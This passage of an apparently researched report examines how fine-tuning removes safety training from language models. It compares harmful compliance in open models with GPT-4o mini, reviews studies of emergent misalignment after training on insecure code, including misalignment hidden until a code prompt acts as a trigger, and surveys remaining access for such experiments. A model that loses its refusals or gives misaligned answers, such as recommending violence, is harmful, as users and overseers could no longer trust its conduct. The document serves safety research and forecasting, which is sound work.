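| Copies with different seeds | 5 per dataset | 5 on Alpaca, 1 on Dolly |
| Requests fulfilled after training | More, on both datasets | Fewer on average, on both datasets |

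After training, harmful compliance rose in all four combinations of open model and dataset but fell in GPT-4o mini. The paper plots the GPT-4o mini scores without giving the numbers, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

The measurements were noisy. Scores for Llama copies with different seeds differed by up to nine percentage points. A single copy also gave different totals when the researchers repeated the same questions at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the answers, and these totals generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. The five GPT-4o mini copies trained on Alpaca varied widely even at a temperature of zero. A team that trained only one copy could have substantially overestimated or underestimated the fall.

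Cost is one reason there was only one copy for Dolly. A GPT-4o mini job cost $37.95 on Dolly, which has longer examples, and $17.42 on Alpaca. During testing, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark questions are requests for political persuasion. The researchers dropped those ten and continued with the remaining 430.

### Why GPT-4o mini became safer

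The researchers suggest that OpenAI has built safeguards into its fine-tuning service. They cite the job log, which shows that OpenAI spent about 13 minutes on a safety evaluation, testing the trained model against its usage policies before enabling it.

That test is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It can stop a customer from using a harmful model, but there is no evidence in the log that it changes the model. The paper mentions no blocked jobs that could have biased the sample. Blocking would also do more to keep the score from rising than to push it below the untouched model's score.

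The researchers suggest that OpenAI could instead have mixed safety examples into the training, or filtered the model's answers as it gave them. Their results on toxic language count somewhat against a strict filter. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini complied with requests for hate speech or threats, some of its answers were more toxic than anything the original model produced. The open models' worst answers were similarly bad, although those models differed from GPT-4o mini in how often they complied.

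Harmful compliance can also fall without any intervention by a provider. The researchers had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it fell slightly below its level before training after one epoch. Training seems to do less damage when the data resemble what the model would have written. The original Alpaca and Dolly answers may have been closer to what GPT-4o mini would have written than to what the Llama model would have.

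The open models may be the unusual ones in this comparison. The paper describes Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions that had only pretraining. If the researchers used those versions, the models had few refusals to lose. Alpaca and Dolly would have taught them to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones, so a rise in compliance would be no surprise. GPT-4o mini already followed instructions and had safety training. The open and closed models would then have started from such different points that comparing them could provide little evidence about fine-tuning a safety-trained model.

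Earlier GPT runs suggest that the result may be particular to GPT-4o mini. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo became more harmful after training on the same two collections, so closed models are not always safe to train on ordinary data. In Bowen and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o refused less often after training on book passages, but GPT-4o mini did not. Size is a poor explanation for the disagreement, since GPT-4o mini has about 8 billion parameters by an unconfirmed estimate, close to Mistral's 7 billion.

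Whatever the cause, a forecast from these two open models would have had the wrong sign. Anyone using open models to make a forecast for GPT-4o mini should therefore not assume that the rest of the dataset has the same effect on open and closed models. The result doesn't carry over directly to harmful data, since Murphy and colleagues sharply raised GPT-4o mini's harmfulness score with 100 harmful examples.

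### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence to make money quickly, while a copy trained on secure code did not. The team also found the effect in open models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, this has since become the standard open model for studying the effect.

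GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20 percent on eight questions that the team picked because they produced interesting answers, and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5 percent of the time, against 0.2 percent for a copy trained on secure code. The insecure-code model still refused 98.1 percent of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, compared with 99.0 percent for the original GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different change from the loss of refusals, and the trend for harmful answers in the 24 open models does not directly forecast it.

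### Thirteen models, one of them closed

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained one copy of each of 12 open models on the insecure code and another on the secure code, repeating this for most models with a different seed. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings and scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They measured emergent misalignment as the secure-code copy's score minus the insecure-code copy's score. The table gives averages over the available runs.

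| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 3.74 |
| GPT-4o | About 200 (outside estimate) | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, base | 671 | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 70 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 0.00 |
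| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | −0.97 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and gap across all 13 models (p = 0.012). The correlation is 0.75 when calculated from the averages in the table with size on a logarithmic scale. Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, two of the 12 open models, showed a significant gap with both seeds.

The gap also grows with size in most comparisons within a series, including those in Qwen3, in GPT-OSS and between the two Llama base models. Between the safety-trained Llama models, it shrinks from 0.20 at 8 billion parameters to −0.02 at 70 billion. But much of the overall correlation comes from two versions of one very large DeepSeek model. Without them, the correlation among the other ten open models falls to about 0.49, which is not significant. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models could account for the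 result, and suggest that there may be a threshold near 200 billion parameters instead of a steady rise.

GPT-4o can serve as a test point for a trend fitted only to the 12 open models. A straight line fitted to their gaps against the logarithm of model size predicts a gap of 1.45 at 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o's gap of 2.38 is well above that, and about twice the gap of Qwen3 235B, the open model closest to it in size. But the 95 percent prediction interval for a single new model runs from about −0.6 to 3.5, so GPT-4o is consistent with the line. It is also consistent with size having no effect, because predicting the open-model average regardless of size gives 0.72, with an interval of roughly −2.1 to 3.5.

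Even GPT-4o's position relative to the line is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives its scores on the same benchmark as 90.4 percent after secure code and 77.0 percent after insecure code. If those are the same scores multiplied by ten, the gap on the original scale is 1.34, which puts GPT-4o almost exactly on the line. The paper doesn't explain why the two tables differ.

The training recipe matters as much as the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 percent of the default, the gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7 percent of what it had learned about writing insecure code. This change alone moved GPT-4o from far above the open-model line to far below it. In the open models, too, misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task.

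The stronger correlation, 0.90, comes from a second experiment, which trained models on reckless medical advice. Every open model became misaligned, the larger ones more so. The result covers only the 12 open models, so there is no closed model to test the trend on. The misalignment is also less clearly emergent, because some of the test sentences concern human safety and welfare, which is close to what the medical data taught.

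### Newer comparisons

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned two closed and two open models on the insecure and secure code and scored their answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions on a scale from 0 to 100. All four models are large, or presumably so, so the comparison avoids the smaller sizes at which open models rarely show emergent misalignment.

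| Model | Secure code | Insecure code | Gap | Coherence after insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o's gap falls between those of the two open models, and the sampling error is too large to distinguish it from Qwen3 235B's. The larger Qwen model has the larger gap, as a size trend would predict, but it is also from a newer series. GPT-4.1's gap stands out from the other three. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the difference could come from a larger model, different training or greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning settings.

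The coherence scores make the open models' results harder to interpret. The fine-tuned GPT models still wrote sensible answers, but the Qwen models often did not, and only 140 of the 240 answers from the insecure Qwen3.5 model received a usable alignment score. Secure code damaged Qwen3's coherence even more, lowering it to 45.6, so the settings were probably too harsh for that model. Costa and Vicente had to leave out DeepSeek V3.1 because it answered most questions with code. DeepSeek V3.1 showed the strongest emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, which used the same kind of data but a different training recipe.

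GPT-4o's result also varies between laboratories. On the same eight questions, its gap was 28.0 in Costa and Vicente's experiment and 11.7 in Schreiber and Goldstein's. With so much variation, GPT-4o's result is of little use for judging the line through the open models, which is itself uncertain.

Results from open and closed models match more closely when benign data dilute the insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers seemed almost entirely aligned on the usual questions. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The misbehaviour returned when the researchers used a system prompt to request answers in the form of code.

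| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, misaligned answers with the code prompt | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers with the code prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of hidden misalignment in DeepSeek V3.1. These results show a limit to the rule that the number of harmful examples matters rather than their share. Souly and colleagues measured behaviour that followed a trigger, and the code prompt works much like a trigger. With the code prompt, GPT-4o misbehaved almost as often when 20 percent of the examples were harmful as when 90 percent were. Without it, a small amount of benign data hid the misalignment, so a forecast based only on the number of harmful examples would have been badly wrong.

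The newest comparison of model sizes, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), includes no closed models. It trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Its overall measure is 0 if fine-tuning changes nothing and 1 if the model always misbehaves afterwards.

| Series | Smaller model | Larger model |
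| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 0.236 (8B) | 0.197 (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.217 (4B) | 0.220 (12B) |

Schreiber and Goldstein found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, was the most susceptible and scored 0.565, compared with 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B. Ministral also lost general ability during training, which may account for part of its score. Their Qwen3 result is the reverse of one they cite from 2025, in which Qwen3 models trained on medical data gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time at 32 billion parameters and at most 9 percent at 8 billion.

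The lack of a trend below 70 billion parameters is consistent with a threshold near 200 billion. When trained on insecure code, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that smaller open models rarely show the effect. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, and their LoRA settings did not suit every model equally. In Qwen3.8 27B, which barely changed, LoRA reached the attention components of only 16 of the 64 layers because of the model's unusual design. Its score of 0.001 may therefore be low because the training could alter so little of the model.

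## Which closed-model runs can still be made

OpenAI's active customers can still fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both until 6 January 2027. They can no longer fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and OpenAI never opened GPT-5 to public fine-tuning. New evidence about large models will mostly have to come from open-weight models, from developers' tests on their own models, or from outside evaluators with special access from a developer.

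### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is closing fine-tuning in three steps, according to its *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so. On 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost the ability to fine-tune. The remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. The July step may have shut out many of the teams behind the earlier experiments, since a research group has little reason to keep querying a model after publishing its results.

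Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. By November, it had dropped all three from its list of coming shutdowns, which suggests it removed them on schedule. The same list gives 14 January 2027 as the last day for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including fine-tuned copies. A customer who starts a fine-tuning job on the last day OpenAI allows will have little more than a week to query the resulting model.

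| Model | New jobs at OpenAI | Fine-tuned copies at OpenAI | New jobs at Microsoft, existing customers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Ended | Due for removal 23 October 2026 | Not listed |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Ended | Due for removal 23 October 2026 | Until at least 14 April 2027 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Until 6 January 2027 | Until 14 January 2027 | Until at least 1 April 2027 |
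| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Until 6 January 2027 | Until 14 January 2027 | Until at least 14 April 2027 |

The remaining month is long enough for useful work, because Murphy and colleagues' jobs took at most four hours and cost about $50 each. Researchers can still test the slope of the open-model trend with either the GPT-4o pair or the GPT-4.1 pair. The most useful jobs would train on few enough harmful examples to keep scores well below the maximum, and would test the models on all 313 StrongREJECT questions. Repeating GPT-4o mini's run on the code flaw would also be worthwhile, since both of the 2024 results that go against the trend depend on that one score.

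Anyone who still has a fine-tuned model from an earlier experiment could run it on the full question set before 14 January and save its answers. Other researchers could then grade those answers with a different judge years later, which they couldn't do with only the average score.

### GPT-5 and reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI's customers could never train a GPT-5 model on their own examples through the public service. Besides supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI sold reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of finished answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for this method.

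Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 as a private preview in May 2026. At the end of that month, it moved the service to "gated GA", meaning a finished product that customers need approval to use. Some organisations can therefore train GPT-5, but access isn't public.

A result from a reinforcement fine-tuning run would also be hard to compare with the open-model trend. The supervised runs gave the model one written answer to imitate for each harmful example, whereas 100 prompts in reinforcement fine-tuning could produce many hundreds of answers, and the grader's design affects how much the model learns from each. OpenAI warns in its guide that the method can't teach a task at which the model never succeeds, because there is nothing to reward. A model that refused every harmful request at the start might score zero afterwards for this reason alone, so the score would be weak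 evidence of how the model would respond to training on written examples.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft is now the best place to repeat the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 runs, but only for existing customers. The dates in the table come from Microsoft's June 2026 plan, which also keeps the fine-tuned models running until October 2027. Microsoft had already extended the period in February. In a post titled *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), it promised training on those two models only until the end of September 2026 and gave newcomers until 31 March to become customers.

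GPT-4.1 nano is also on Microsoft's list, so an existing customer could train three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the same data. The results would show whether the score changes steadily with size or jumps at one step, which two sizes can't show.

A Microsoft run could still differ from an earlier OpenAI run because of the service, since the two companies may use different default settings and screening. Researchers could partly check for this with an open-weight model. As of May, Microsoft also let customers fine-tune several of these, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A researcher could train Llama 3.3 70B on the same harmless habit twice, once through Microsoft and once on rented machines with known settings. If the two copies learned the habit equally well, hidden settings would be a less likely explanation for odd results from Microsoft's service. They would still be a possible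 explanation, because Microsoft might treat the GPT models differently.

Google and Amazon are less certain options. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini models through Google and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, but published accounts disagree on whether customers can still train Gemini or Claude models. If access remains, the services would be most useful for testing two sizes of Gemini, because Google did not screen out harmful data in the earlier runs, so no scores were missing.

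### The gaps that will stay

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, and Zhan and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's with 340 in their main run. Neither study found the smallest number of examples needed, and outsiders can no longer look for it. The disagreement between Qi and colleagues and Pelrine and colleagues over GPT-3.5 Turbo will also remain unresolved, although a few jobs with matching questions would probably have settled it.

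The loss of GPT-4 also rules out new comparisons between it and GPT-4o mini, the two models best suited to showing whether size or capability drives the trend. The GPT-4o scores that screening withheld in 2024 will probably stay missing too, because any rerun would have to pass screening again.

The newest closed model in the table, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. There is no public test point for forecasts about any of OpenAI's later models.

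The closure also changes which forecasts matter. FAR AI argued in 2025 that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of an "evil twin" that is equally capable and willing to do anything. If customers can't train a model, they can't make this twin, so a forecast would matter mainly to a developer considering reopening a fine-tuning service or publishing a model's weights, and to anyone worried that the weights might be stolen.

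### Very large open-weight models

Open-weight models are now much closer to the frontier than any closed model that the public can fine-tune. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

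Other estimates of the lag are similar. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, as measured by its own capability index. These estimates compare public models, and developers may have had stronger private ones.

A researcher can train an open-weight model with full control of the settings and no screening. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. They also list better tests of deliberate tampering among the field's unsolved problems.

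FAR AI's work on DeepSeek-R1 is a weaker test of large models than it seems. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model that scored above 0.80 in *Illusory Safety* was R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, and FAR AI's summary describes its safeguards as "illusory and easily removed", like those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. The regression on 24 open models already covered sizes up to 72 billion, so the distilled model doesn't extend the range, and its score was also near the ceiling.

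Llama 3.1 405B, which Dombrowski and colleagues trained on 51 harmful examples, is a better large test point. If the regression uses the natural logarithm, it predicts that this model should score about 0.11 higher than a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The model's compliance with dangerous biology requests was only 0.02 higher than that of Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is loose, because the regression predicts StrongREJECT scores rather than compliance with biology requests, and the larger model's learning rate differed from the one used for most other sizes. Still, it suggests that the rise with model size may flatten among large models.

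Even when a model's size is public, it may be unclear whether to use its total or active parameter count. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. The trend predicts that Ergo will score 0.17 higher than a 72-billion-parameter model if total parameters matter, and 0.02 lower if active ones do. Unlike the secret size of a GPT model, the right count to use can be determined by experiment, by fine-tuning several mixture-of-experts models with different ratios of total to active parameters and checking which count predicts the scores better.

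Distillation is another complication. The blogger thezvi thinks that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, partly on outputs from Claude (*On Kimi K3*, July 2026). Bowen and colleagues suggested that distillation might explain why larger Gemma 2 models learned less from harmful data than smaller ones. If both guesses are right, the largest open models could be exceptions to the trend for a reason that doesn't apply to the closed models they stand in for. thezvi also expects Kimi K3 to do worse in practice than its benchmark scores suggest, and puts it about six months behind closed models, whereas Raschka's method gives 95 days at release. If thezvi is right, a forecast based on benchmark scores would place Kimi K3 too far along the capability axis.

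Each job also costs far more than $50. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 39 times as many as the largest model in the regression. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 accelerator chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Training a model takes more memory than running it. Few academic groups could afford a full set of doses and seeds on a model of this size, so models of a few hundred billion parameters are more realistic. Schreiber and Goldstein have already fine-tuned DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

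Even with unlimited computing, tests on an open model can't show whether the closed model's developer used different safety training or filtered its training text differently. Casper and colleagues report that removing text about biological risks from a model's original training data can greatly reduce what it knows about them, although one attempt on OpenAI's open models was ineffective. A closed model that never learned the dangerous material might comply after fine-tuning but still give useless answers, and no test on Kimi would reveal this.

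### Developers' own tests

A developer can fine-tune its own closed model without these problems. It knows the model's size, safety training and fine-tuning settings, and it can turn off the screening to get scores for jobs that the screening blocked when customers submitted them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is the best-known published example, and it concerns an open-weight model. OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what an attacker could do with it after release. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology and trained the model on hacking competitions for cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas.

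In this kind of test, OpenAI used a great deal of training because it wanted the most dangerous model that a well-equipped attacker could produce. A worst-case result can show that a forecast of danger was too high or too low, but it provides almost no evidence about the open-model trend, which concerns whether larger models need fewer examples.

To test the trend, a developer would need to train at least two sizes of one model on several small doses of harmful data and publish every score. It could keep the parameter counts secret and reveal only the ratio of the sizes. Readers would still have to trust the developer's choice of doses, its account of the runs, and its willingness to publish embarrassing results.

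### Fine-tuning access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could remove much of the need to trust the developer. The evaluator would choose the data, the doses and the judge, and record a forecast before training. The developer would then train the models on its own machines, without the customer screening, and let the evaluator query them, so the weights would never leave the company. The developer could also disclose the size ratio and training settings under a confidentiality agreement, or agree to use the same LoRA rank and learning rate as the runs on open models.

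An agreement with the developer would remove the main unknowns in the public GPT runs only if it covered all of them. An evaluator with access to one model and no information about its size would have little more than Bowen and colleagues had in 2024, apart from scores for the blocked jobs. Access to the data and settings without the finished model would be even less useful, because the evaluator would have to rely on answers the developer selected.

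Other researchers couldn't repeat the work without their own access, and the developer could end the arrangement or object to publication. Publishing the forecast and the full plan before training starts would reduce the risk from the developer, since people would notice if the planned results never appeared. Other researchers still couldn't repeat the closed-model run, so the plan should also include an open-weight model that anyone can train, with the closed model as an additional test point.
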